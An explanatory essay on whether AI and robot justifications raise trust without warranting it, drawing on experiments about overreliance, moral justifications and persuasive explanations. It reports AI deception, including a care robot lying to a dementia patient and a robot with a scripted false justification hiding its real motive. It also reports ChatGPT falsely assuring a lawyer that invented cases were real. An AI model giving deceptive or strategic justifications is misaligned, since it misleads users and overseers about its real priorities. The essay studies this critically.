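# Can an AI System's Justifications Raise Trust in It Without Warranting That Trust?

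## What trust, warrant and justification mean here

AI systems increasingly give reasons for what they do. A chatbot that answers a factual question usually adds a paragraph of supporting detail. Many products show a summary of the text a model wrote before answering, and an assistant that acts on someone's behalf usually gives a reason when that person objects. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable, rests partly on the hope that such reasons will increase trust, but it is disputed whether they should.

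One view is that AI systems owe people justifications and deserve more trust when they give them. Another is that justifications mainly persuade. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which people took an explanation as a general sign of competence without weighing its content. A third view is that a justification has value only to the extent that its reader can check it.

In an August 2024 experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions, each with a response from a fictitious assistant called Theta. The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. One question was whether all people are born with fingerprints. In one version, Theta answered yes and explained fluently that prints form between the 10th and 16th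 weeks of gestation, that genes and environment shape them together, and that even identical twins have different ones. The right answer is no, because a rare genetic condition, adermatoglyphia, leaves some people with smooth fingertips from birth. The details in Theta's explanation sound like ones an expert would mention, but none of them bears on whether anyone is born without fingerprints.

Across the experiment, participants accepted wrong answers 82.8 percent of the time when the answers came with a paragraph like this, and 78.2 percent of the time without one. Both figures are high partly because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong unaided.

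### Justifications and their authors

A justification is the set of reasons an AI system offers in support of an answer or an action. Many studies call this an "explanation", which can also mean an account of how the model arrived at its answer. Kim and colleagues take care not to confuse the two. The fingerprint paragraph offers grounds for thinking the answer correct, and these may have nothing to do with how the model arrived at it. A justification is *faithful* if it states what produced the output. A *post-hoc* justification is one the system writes after the answer is fixed, while a *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes beforehand. A system that has acted, rather than only answered, may also offer a *moral* justification, which names the norm or value the action upheld. For example, "I did not forward the file because your colleague had not agreed to share her medical details"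 is a moral justification, whereas "because a filter flagged it" gives only a cause.

Justifications also differ in their authors' intent, which the text alone may not reveal. Someone who believed that everyone has fingerprints could write the earlier fingerprint paragraph in good faith, and it would be sincere but mistaken. Someone else with the same belief might include the detail about twins because readers like it. The justification would then be *strategic*, meaning chosen for its effect on the reader, though a strategic justification need not aim at any false belief. A third person, who knew about adermatoglyphia and wanted the reader to believe the wrong answer, could write the same paragraph word for word, and it would be *deceptive*, even if every statement in it were true. Saying that a machine "knew" or "wanted" something requires evidence from outside the text, for instance that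 the model answers differently when nobody has asked it to argue a side.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The worry that people trust machines too much or too little is older than language models. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the computerised decision aids of the 1980s. The review also reports that researchers still have no shared definition of "appropriate" trust, and that many confuse trust with reliance.

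*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives the most careful definitions. It says that a person trusts a system when she believes it will behave in a particular way, called a contract, and accepts being vulnerable if it does not. One contract might be that the system's answers are correct, and another that it does not discriminate by race. A person can trust a system to keep one of these contracts but not the other. Trust also requires risk. A loan officer who uses an automated credit score trusts it only if a wrong score could harm her and she knows the score could be wrong.

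Trustworthiness is a property of the system, not of the person who trusts it. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. People may trust a system that is not trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is. For the same reason, it is a mistake to argue that a system is trustworthy because it is explainable. Bigdeli et al. (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, object that explanations can mislead or be uninformative, and that even a good explanation does not make the system trustworthy.

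Reliance is what a person does with the output, such as accepting an answer. It is only loosely related to trust. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of .425 between people's stated trust in the system and how often they followed its advice, so trust accounted for about 18 percent of the variation. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to use it. In a 1994 experiment that Mehrotra and colleagues describe, information about an expert system gave people a better sense of its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. Accepting a wrong output is *overreliance*, however much the person says they trust the system.

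### When trust is warranted

Jacovi and colleagues define trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the trustworthiness would change the trust. It is not enough for trust to match the system's reliability. Their example is a user who trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. Attractive interfaces and accurate models tend to go together, since both take money to build. But if someone secretly made the model worse and left the interface alone, this user would trust it just as much, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent.

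The same thing can happen with prose. Suppose Ana's assistant gets nine in ten of her questions right, and Ana expects that accuracy because its justifications read so well. Then the company that runs the assistant moves her to a cheaper model, which is right six times in ten but writes equally well. Ana still expects nine in ten. Her trust was unwarranted before the switch too, but it did no harm then because her expectation happened to be correct. Her colleague Ben also expected nine in ten, so the two would have given identical answers to a trust questionnaire the day before the switch. But Ben based his estimate on checking a few answers each week, so it starts to fall after the switch.

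A single measurement of trust therefore cannot establish warrant. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring trust again. The change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Some studies use "warranted" more loosely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) counts trust as warranted whenever a participant switched to the AI's suggestion and the suggestion was right. This count is useful, but it would classify Ana's trust as warranted nine times out of ten.

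*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) provides a real example of unwarranted trust. Participants saw explanations of a model that predicted academic success from race and gender alone, although it could have used grades. Adding more nominally explanatory data increased their trust in the model without improving the model.

Trust based on good justifications would be warranted if a system could write them only when its answers were right, because making the system worse would then make its justifications worse too. So whether such trust is warranted depends on how closely the quality of the justifications matches the correctness of the answers.

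### When a justification is evidence

Probability theory has a standard measure for this, the likelihood ratio. Take how often a justification of a given kind appears with right answers, and divide by how often it appears with wrong ones. The ratio shows how far the justification should move a reader:

odds that the answer is right, after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

If a system is right 70 times in 100, the odds that an answer is right are 7 to 3 before the reader sees its justification. Suppose a convincing justification comes with 90 percent of the system's right answers and 45 percent of its wrong ones. The ratio of those rates is 2, so a convincing justification raises the odds to 14 to 3, and the reader should be about 82 percent confident. If a convincing justification comes with every answer, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 7 to 3. A reader who then feels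 more confident after reading has made a mistake, however good the justification is.

In the Theta experiment, the ratio seems to have been close to 1 for readers who relied on a general impression. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. When a justification came without links to sources, the average was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Such similar averages do not prove that the ratings were distributed equally, but they suggest that a general impression did little to help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues read the texts closely and found contradictions in three of the 12 justifications for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right ones. One justification for the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of about 430 million.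 A reader who noticed such a contradiction would have had strong evidence against the answer, but participants accepted the self-contradicting responses 69.7 percent of the time.

Jacovi and colleagues describe a case in which an explanation is informative. A model is right only half the time, but most of its errors affect one part of the population. An explanation that reveals this doesn't change the model's accuracy, but it lets a user work out which outputs to accept.

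The lawyer Steven Schwartz had evidence of both kinds in 2023, when he used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit against the airline Avianca and it invented several court decisions. He asked it whether one of them, *Varghese*, was real. The law firm Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT assured him the cases were in reputable databases such as Westlaw. If a chatbot gives that assurance for real and invented cases alike, the assurance has a likelihood ratio of 1. Schwartz had also searched for the full decision himself and failed to find it, which is far more likely to happen with an invented case than with a real one, but he relied on the assurance. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) records his testimony that "I just never thought it could be made up."

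### One hundred answers

To see how justifications can affect a person's decisions, suppose a user sees 100 answers and accepts or rejects each one. Adding justifications raises the share of right answers she accepts from 80 to 90 percent, and the share of wrong answers she accepts from 40 to 60 percent. Her decision is correct when she accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| | 70 right, 30 wrong: without | 70 right, 30 wrong: with | 50 right, 50 wrong: without | 50 right, 50 wrong: with |
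|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 56 | 63 | 40 | 45 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 | 18 | 20 | 30 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 75 | 70 | 65 |
| Ratio of acceptance rates | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

With the more accurate system, the results can support almost any conclusion, depending on the measure. With justifications, she relies on the system more, accepting 81 answers instead of 68. She also makes 75 correct decisions instead of 74, so by that measure justifications help. But she accepts 18 wrong answers instead of 12, and her *discernment*, the rate at which she accepts right answers divided by the rate at which she accepts wrong ones, falls from 2.0 to 1.5. Discernment is a likelihood ratio, so it affects what a colleague can infer from knowing only that she accepted an answer. The colleague used to have good reason to believe the answer, with odds of 56 to 12 that it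 was right, and now has less, with odds of 63 to 18.

The gain of one correct decision comes from accepting seven more right answers and six more wrong ones, so it becomes a loss if accepting a wrong answer does more than 7/6 as much harm as refusing a right one. In a court filing or a prescription, it surely does. With these acceptance rates, justifications also increase the number of correct decisions only if right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one. At 50 right and 50 wrong, they reduce correct decisions from 70 to 65.

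Neither a rise in trust nor a rise in overreliance is enough to show that justifications did harm. In the Theta experiment, justifications without sources raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 points and acceptance of right answers by 11. Participants still did slightly better on average, though the difference between the two rises may be noise.

A study therefore has to report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, compare both with a condition without justifications, and report how often the system was right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measure the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and warn that a user who rejects everything would score best on this measure. It also helps to record people's own answers before they see the AI's, since someone who already agreed has not relied on it. *Knowing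 About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for how often people who start out wrong switch when the system is right, and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the system is wrong.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, chosen because they measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance, and only eight reported how often people rejected correct advice. Even a study that reported all three measures would not distinguish Ana from Ben unless it also made the system worse partway through and measured whose trust changed.

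## The view that AI systems should justify themselves

Some people hold that anyone affected by a decision has a moral or legal right to reasons for it, whatever effect those reasons have on trust. The psychologists Bertram Malle and Elizabeth Phillips, who study how people judge robots, make a different argument, about trust itself, in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, written with Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024). A robot that cares for patients or works in a shop has a social role, and people expect it to follow the norms of that role. The paper defines a norm as a directive that enough members of a community follow and enough of them demand of each other.

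Norms can conflict, though. An honest answer can be rude, and being fair can mean letting down a friend. In such cases even a well-designed robot has to break one norm to follow another. Someone who sees only the violation will probably trust the robot less, even if it is trustworthy and made the choice she would have made. A justification could prevent this mistake by showing her which norm the robot upheld. If she disagrees with the choice, she at least learns how the robot ranks the two norms, so she can predict what it will do next time and argue for a different ranking.

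This is a good argument because it includes a drawback of robots not justifying themselves that warnings about overreliance tend to leave out, and it doesn't depend on anyone trusting a robot more than the robot deserves.

### Explanations and moral justifications

Only some kinds of reason can justify what an AI system does. In one of the stories that Rosero and colleagues wrote for their study, Maria, a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her home-care robot when her husband will be back. He died about three years earlier, but the robot tells her he will be home soon.

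Suppose Maria's daughter overhears this and objects. If the robot replies, "I said it so that she would stop asking," it has given an explanation. The daughter could understand the goal of the lie and still be appalled. The robot could instead offer a moral justification: "I said it because the truth would have made her grieve all over again, and sparing her that mattered more than being honest." Here the robot admits that it broke a norm, which Rosero and colleagues call the *standing* norm, and names the *superseding* norm that outweighed it.

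Each of the study's 498 participants read one of three stories. In the second, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly records video during a guest's stay. In the third, a robot working in a shop complains that carrying a couch will leave it sore, although it can't feel anything, and a worried colleague tells it to stop and gets another worker to take over. Participants rated their approval from −100 to +100 and then wrote how they would justify what the robot had done.

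| Story | Mean approval | Gave one of the common justifications | Wrote that nothing could justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Maria | 22.7 | 98 of 169 | 10 |
| Secret recording | −74.6 | 38 of 161 | 58 |
| Pretended soreness | −39.3 | 45 of 166 | 38 |

On average, people approved of the lie to Maria, even though most of them called it deceptive. The justifications they gave were mostly about preventing harm or sparing her feelings, which fits the idea that people forgive breaking a norm when they can see that it served a more important one. The three stories differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The justifications also came from the participants, and Rosero and colleagues point out that the same words might not be credible coming from the robot.

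### Whether justifications repair trust

The main evidence that justifications restore trust comes from Phillips and Malle (2025), in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*. In three experiments with 3,596 participants, justifications reduced moral disapproval of a robot and restored its perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did. The effect held even when participants disagreed with what the robot had done. Phillips and Malle conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular violation and still consider it generally competent to make trustworthy decisions. Maria's daughter, for example, might think the robot's lie was wrong but be reassured that it had considered her mother's feelings.

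Chance is an unlikely explanation, because there were many participants and the later experiments replicated and extended the first. *When Robots Say No* (2025) adds some support from live interaction. Participants played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them straight away. When the robot explained its refusal, trust recovered over the rest of the game. The game ended too soon to show whether trust would eventually have recovered without the explanation.

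Other researchers have found much weaker effects. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* reports experiments in which a robot accounted for morally ambiguous behaviour in one of five ways, for instance as doing what is good, what is logical or what is normal. The choice of account made no significant difference to participants' judgments when they saw the robot on video. When the robot was in the room, the choice made little difference to their judgments and none to their trust. A defender of justifications could reply that calling an action good explains much less than saying which norm it upheld and what it sacrificed to do so. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compares explanation with apology, denial, compensation and silence after both moral and performance failures, and reports that compensation worked best.

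An AI's moral advice can also sway people when it comes without reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) used the dilemma of whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five people on a railway track. Among participants advised in favour of pushing, 70 percent thought it right when the advice came with an argument and 77 percent when it came without one, a difference that was not significant. Among those given an argument against pushing, only 27 percent thought it right. So the advice had a large effect, and the argument did not appear to add to it. Giving advice is different from defending one's own conduct, but the result counts against assuming that people who follow a machine's moral advice are responding to its reasons.

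*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how far a reason can repair trust. In the study, 44 students, mostly Dutch, carried out two virtual reconnaissance missions. Each student followed a partner, either a four-legged robot or a human soldier, who was supposed to steer them around hidden explosives. Partway through each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead, and the partner then explained what had happened. In one mission, the partner blamed an error, saying that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said that it had chosen to recommend the quickest route because they were losing time, knowing that this exposed the student to danger.

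The students used a five-point scale to rate the partner's ability, its benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and its integrity (whether it kept to principles they could accept).

| Account | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
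| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The account of a choice partly restored the partner's perceived ability, left its perceived integrity unchanged and lowered its perceived benevolence further. The admission of error improved all three. The improvement in perceived ability surprised Kox and colleagues, because the partner had just admitted a technical weakness. They suggest that "I failed to advise you correctly" worked as an apology, and they note that some students blamed the sensor rather than the partner. The pattern was the same for the robot and the human. Every student heard an account after every explosion, so some of the recovery may reflect time passing without another explosion, but that can't explain the difference between the two accounts.

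This seems to count against the view that justifications restore trust, but there are two replies. First, "we were losing time" is closer to an explanation than to a moral justification, because it gives a goal without saying why that goal was worth risking someone's life. The partner might have done better by saying whom a delay would have endangered. Second, as Kox and colleagues themselves argue, trust *should* fall when a person learns that her partner puts speed above her safety. This second reply works only if the partner's account is true, because a reason ought to tell her what the partner's priorities really are.

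### Justifications computed from the decision

There is a way to build a robot so that its justifications have to match its decisions. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, describe a simulated robot that goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one of them. It is able to walk out without paying, but it has a rule against that. It follows two rules, written in a version of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time:

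1. ⟨o⟩ G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))
2. ⟨o⟩ F (leave ∧ holding(o))

G means "always", F means "at some point", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The first rule is never to leave the store holding an object *o* that the robot hasn't bought, and the second is to leave holding the objects its user wants. The ⟨o⟩ at the front means that violations are counted object by object, so stealing two things is worse than stealing one. The rule against stealing also has a higher priority, so no number of extra items can make up for a single theft. The robot works out the violations for each possible plan and picks a plan with the fewest, comparing plans on the higher-priority rule first.

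| Plan | Objects stolen (rule 1) | Objects left behind (rule 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch | 0 | 1 |
| Take nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buy the watch, steal the glasses | 1 | 0 |
| Steal both | 2 | 0 |

The first two plans tie for best, and the robot buys the glasses. When someone asks why it did something, the program searches for an alternative plan in which the robot doesn't do it, and compares the violations in the two plans. When asked why it didn't bring everything, the robot answers that it could have, but only by breaking a more important rule. If pressed, it describes the alternative plan and says that leaving with glasses it hasn't paid for is worse than leaving without the watch. If the question rests on a false assumption, the robot corrects it, and if no alternative exists, it says so.

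The robot's answer about the glasses is the most telling. When asked why it bought them, it says it could have avoided buying them without breaking any more important rule, because the watch would have done just as well. The program has no reason to prefer the glasses, so it gives none, whereas somebody writing a justification to impress a customer would probably have found one.

Trust based on such answers could be warranted in the strict sense, because the trust would change if the robot changed. If an engineer swapped the two priorities, the robot would buy one item and steal the other, and the same program would give its user the explanation that leaving something behind was worse than theft. She would then have good reason to stop trusting the robot with her shopping.

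The guarantee depends on the program's assumptions that the robot knows exactly what each action will lead to and has found the best plan. The program can translate only a small part of the logic into English, and the translation loses some of the meaning. For example, the robot states its second rule as "I must leave the store while holding everything", but the actual rule only penalises it for each item it leaves behind. Kasenberg and colleagues knew about this difference and preferred the simpler sentence. The guarantee applies even less to chatbots, because a language model does not compute its justifications from a ranked list of rules. Whether those justifications match what produced its answers has to be tested experimentally.

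Kasenberg and colleagues also tested how 89 people reacted to five transcripts of conversations with the robot, asking, among other things, how far they trusted its "ability to obey norms in a principled way". Some transcripts had the program's own answers. Others had vague answers, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules, with no explanation of which rules or how. A third set gave the same reasons as the program's answers in a clumsy, literal translation of the logic, with phrases like "always not leave the store and holding the glasses".

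People trusted the program's answers significantly more than the clumsy ones (p = .004). The difference between the program's answers and the vague ones fell just short of significance (p = .060), although the paper counts both comparisons as confirming its hypothesis. This is awkward for the view that the reasons themselves earn the trust, because the clumsy answers contained the same reasons, so the clearer gain came from better English. Perhaps people can't give a robot credit for reasons they can't make out, which would be reasonable. But the comparison with the vague answers, which would have shown the value of giving reasons at all, was uncertain, and with so few participants it could have gone either way.

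### The same words from a different robot

The people who read those transcripts could not tell that a planner had produced the answers, because a programmer could have typed the same sentences into a robot that chose its purchases at random. The same problem affects moral justifications generally, and Maria's robot is an example of why this matters.

In the story, the robot's designers want it to keep conversations short so that nobody confuses it with a doctor or a relative. Two robots might both lie to Maria that her husband will be home soon, one to spare her grief and the other because the lie ends the conversation fastest. The second robot's manufacturer has programmed it to say, whenever anyone complains, that it lied to spare her grief. Maria's daughter hears the same justification from both robots, so she has the same grounds for trusting them. Yet the second will also tell Maria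 that she has taken her tablets when she hasn't, if that is the quickest way to stop her asking.

An experiment could test for this by keeping the robot's words fixed and varying its real reason, with some evidence of that reason available to anyone who looked for it. Phillips and Malle report a difference between the effects of justifications and mere explanations, not between those of true and false justifications. Their result is good evidence that justifications raise trust, but whether that trust is warranted depends on how often robots that give such justifications actually act on them.

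In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, both accounts were made up. The explosion was scripted and an experimenter in the next room was steering the robot, so no sensor had failed and no robot had weighed speed against safety. The accounts still affected the students' ratings, and blaming the sensor restored more trust than admitting to a choice. This creates a bad incentive. A company that picked whichever account best restored trust would have its robots blame their sensors, especially when they had knowingly put someone in danger, which would hide the robots' priorities from the people who most needed to know them.

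Moral justifications are also easy to invent. The story about the holiday rental gives no reason for the robot's recording, so participants supplied their own at the researchers' request. Of these participants, 23 suggested that the robot was guarding against robberies, which the story mentions in passing, or otherwise keeping the place safe, and 15 suggested that it was checking the quality of its cleaning. Some of them may have been right, but the owner of the house could give Alex either reason just as easily, whatever the video was really for. Many participants were alert to this, and 111 named the owner or manager as a deceiver in the story.

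Rosero and colleagues partly address this danger. They conclude that hiding what a robot can do may not be justifiable, and they compare their story with a real case in which test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed people in their homes, including someone on the toilet, and the images ended up in social media groups. iRobot defended itself by saying that these people had agreed to the collection of images. But the discussion is about justifying a deception, which is different from a justification that is itself deceptive. For future experiments, they suggest varying whether a robot's justification is weak or strong and whether it refers to norms or goals. They would then measure how persuasive and credible people find the justification, but their suggestions don't include varying whether it is true.

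People have some defence against false justifications, because they notice when a reason doesn't suit the robot giving it. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, asked Americans to imagine a stranger, either a person or a small humanoid robot, offering them a cookie. The stranger says it has just been eating with friends and has some left over. In half the versions it also offers two dollars to anyone who eats one, which tends to make people suspect a hidden motive. The 292 participants included in the analysis rated the story's plausibility on a seven-point scale, giving it an average of 5.45 when a person told it and 2.75 when the robot did. Those who found it less plausible suspected worse intentions, trusted the stranger less and were less likely to take the cookie.

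Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility but did not vary it, and they asked about it only after participants had decided about the cookie and judged the stranger's intentions. Some participants may therefore have distrusted the robot first and found its story implausible as a result. Even if implausibility causes distrust, that distrust protects people only from clumsy falsehoods. Lebrun and colleagues recommend that a robot's explanations be sufficient for what it is offering and plausible given what people think it can do. A robot handing out cookies for an advertiser could meet both conditions by falsely saying that they were left over from a meeting upstairs.

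## The view that justifications persuade whether or not the answer is right

A robot's account of its mistake can restore trust even if somebody made the account up. Some researchers think that the justifications language models attach to their answers do much the same thing without anyone intending it. Their argument has four steps:

1. A language model can write an equally fluent case for a right answer and for a wrong one.
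2. Readers take fluency, length and the mere presence of reasons as signs of competence.
3. Checking the reasons takes effort, so readers often skip it.
4. Justifications therefore make people accept more answers, right and wrong alike.

If the first step is true, a convincing justification has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it gives readers almost no evidence that the answer is right. According to this view, it persuades them anyway, because they judge it by how it sounds.

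An early paper, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), did much to raise this suspicion. Several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed that these gains had appeared only where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the pair, so anything that made people defer to it would have helped. They ran experiments on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. The AI's help improved accuracy, but explanations didn't improve it further. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

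The view's main defenders today are the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University. Palod and colleagues, also in the group, call reasoning traces and post-hoc justifications "persuasive but not informative". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that nobody should judge an answer by how sensible its trace looks, and that making traces look more human is dangerous. They say trust should come from a check of the answer itself by the user, a third party or a program built for that type of problem.

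*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with nearly 50 authors, reaches a similar conclusion. It proposes that experts test and certify AI systems, as they do drugs. Doctors have safely used acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades without fully understanding its mechanism, because clinical trials showed that it works. Neither group wants to abolish justifications. Palod and colleagues favour texts that argue both for and against an answer, and the position paper accepts that explanations help developers find faults.

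### A fluent case for either answer

Theta's justifications received nearly identical ratings for right and wrong answers, which is good evidence for the first step. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are a cruder example. In 2024 they advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* points out that they also gave reasons, such as the health benefits of rocks and the "tackiness" that glue would add.

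Kambhampati's group tested the link between reasons and answers in a setting where a program could check both. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to find paths through mazes. Before each path, the network had to write out the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm. Whether the steps were valid was only loosely correlated with whether the path was correct. Networks trained on steps copied from the wrong mazes did as well as those trained on the right steps, or better. A long list of steps didn't necessarily mean a hard problem either, since a network trained on hard mazes often wrote enormously long lists for a space with no walls. These were specialised networks, so the results may not carry over to chatbots, but they show that valid reasoning and a right answer can occur without each other.

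Training can also make reasoning read better without improving the reasoning. DeepSeek first built a model, R1-Zero, whose traces mixed English and Chinese, then retrained it on carefully selected English traces. Kambhampati and colleagues report that this made the answers less accurate, with no measured gain in the validity of the traces. Palod and colleagues suspect that the more common practice of training models to produce responses that human raters like has a similar effect on post-hoc justifications, because raters like to feel that they have understood. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

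### Empty reasons

The classic evidence that any reason will persuade comes from an experiment at a copying machine. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, approached 120 people who were about to make copies at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

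| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script, saying yes to a favour that came with a reason without attending to what the reason was. When the favour was large, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason.

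The study is weak evidence. Only 15 or 16 people heard each version of the small request. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), calculates that with small and large favours combined, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. For small favours alone, the rise was 33 points with a standard error of 14, which is just large enough to count as significant, but the researchers could have made many such comparisons. Folkes's partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not reproduce the result. In one of its studies, people were more willing to help someone who felt "really sick" than someone who didn't want to wait, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is surely true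 but is a much weaker claim than the one that made the study famous.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea on software. They asked 30 people in Munich to use a mock nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." A third read that the algorithm used the details to work out calorie needs and nutritional values. Two of the ten people without explanations said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

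Eiband and colleagues had ten people per group, so they offer this only as a reason for larger studies. The salad result is also uncertain because the "empty" explanation for the meals had some content. It told people that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation" since the algorithm had calculated it. The four who chose salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise rather than to simply being given a reason.

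A larger experiment avoids this problem by measuring what people learned. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 Americans practise choosing the best age at which to claim Social Security, the US state pension. After each practice question, participants saw the right answer. A third of them also got an explanation with useful information, and another third got one with no new information. On a later test without help, those given useful explanations earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than either other group, while the uninformative explanations did not help. Yet participants rated the two kinds of explanation as equally satisfying, so people's sense that an explanation has helped them is a poor guide to whether it has.

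Other studies have found no general increase in trust when an AI gives reasons. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised people's stated trust in a classifier. They lowered it when the classifier was 97 percent accurate, and nonsensical ones also lowered it when the classifier was 76 percent accurate. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess, with an AI's help, whether songs had won the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations, and participants tended to go with their own intuitions. Shymanski and colleagues also describe an experiment in which empty explanations raised trust only if people thought a human had given them. Giving a reason probably matters most when readers have no opinion of their own and notice nothing odd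 in the reason, which is common when someone asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject.

### Longer justifications

The best evidence on length comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In the experiments that varied length, 179 Americans each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some of the questions were multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and others were trivia. The model picked its answer first and then justified it in several ways. Each version said that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Some versions said only that, in about nine words, while others went on to give a short justification (24 to 34 words) or a long one (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model). Since the answer was the same in every version,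 the length of a justification carried no information about whether the answer was right.

People were still more confident in the answer when the justification was longer. The Bayes factor comparing long justifications with short ones was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it didn't. The Bayes factor comparing short justifications with none was over 100.

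Long justifications didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, participants had rated the right one as more likely to be correct 54 percent of the time with long justifications and 57 percent with only a statement of confidence. Guessing would give 50 percent. The Bayes factor of 0.23 moderately favours no real difference between the two conditions. The models had better information about which answers were right than their explanations conveyed. In a companion experiment with ordinary explanations, the models' internal probabilities favoured the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for the ratings of people who read the explanations.

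Participants' confidence fell sharply when the model's text expressed uncertainty, so they were paying attention to signs of reliability in the text. When it contained no useful signs, they seem to have relied on its length instead.

Length may matter less in conversation. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), roughly 400 people chatted with an assistant, and neither the length nor the readability of its answers predicted how much it persuaded them. But both changed along with the features the experiment was designed to test, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effects of length or readability.

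### The effort of checking

Psychologists distinguish between weighing a message's arguments and judging it by quick cues, such as how expert the speaker sounds. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) cite research finding that people rely more on cues when evaluating a source takes more effort. They analysed 368,644 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations in real chatbot conversations. Users asked for grounds or disputed the claim in 28.7 percent of these replies and carried on in the rest. Some of those who carried on may have looked the matter up elsewhere, which the logs would not record.

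The chatbots rarely made their answers easy to check. Of those answers, 31.9 percent invoked an authority such as research or experts, but only 1.33 percent contained a web address. A user who reads that "according to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday" has to find the notice herself. If she asks the chatbot whether it is sure, as Schwartz did about the invented cases, she is only consulting the same source again.

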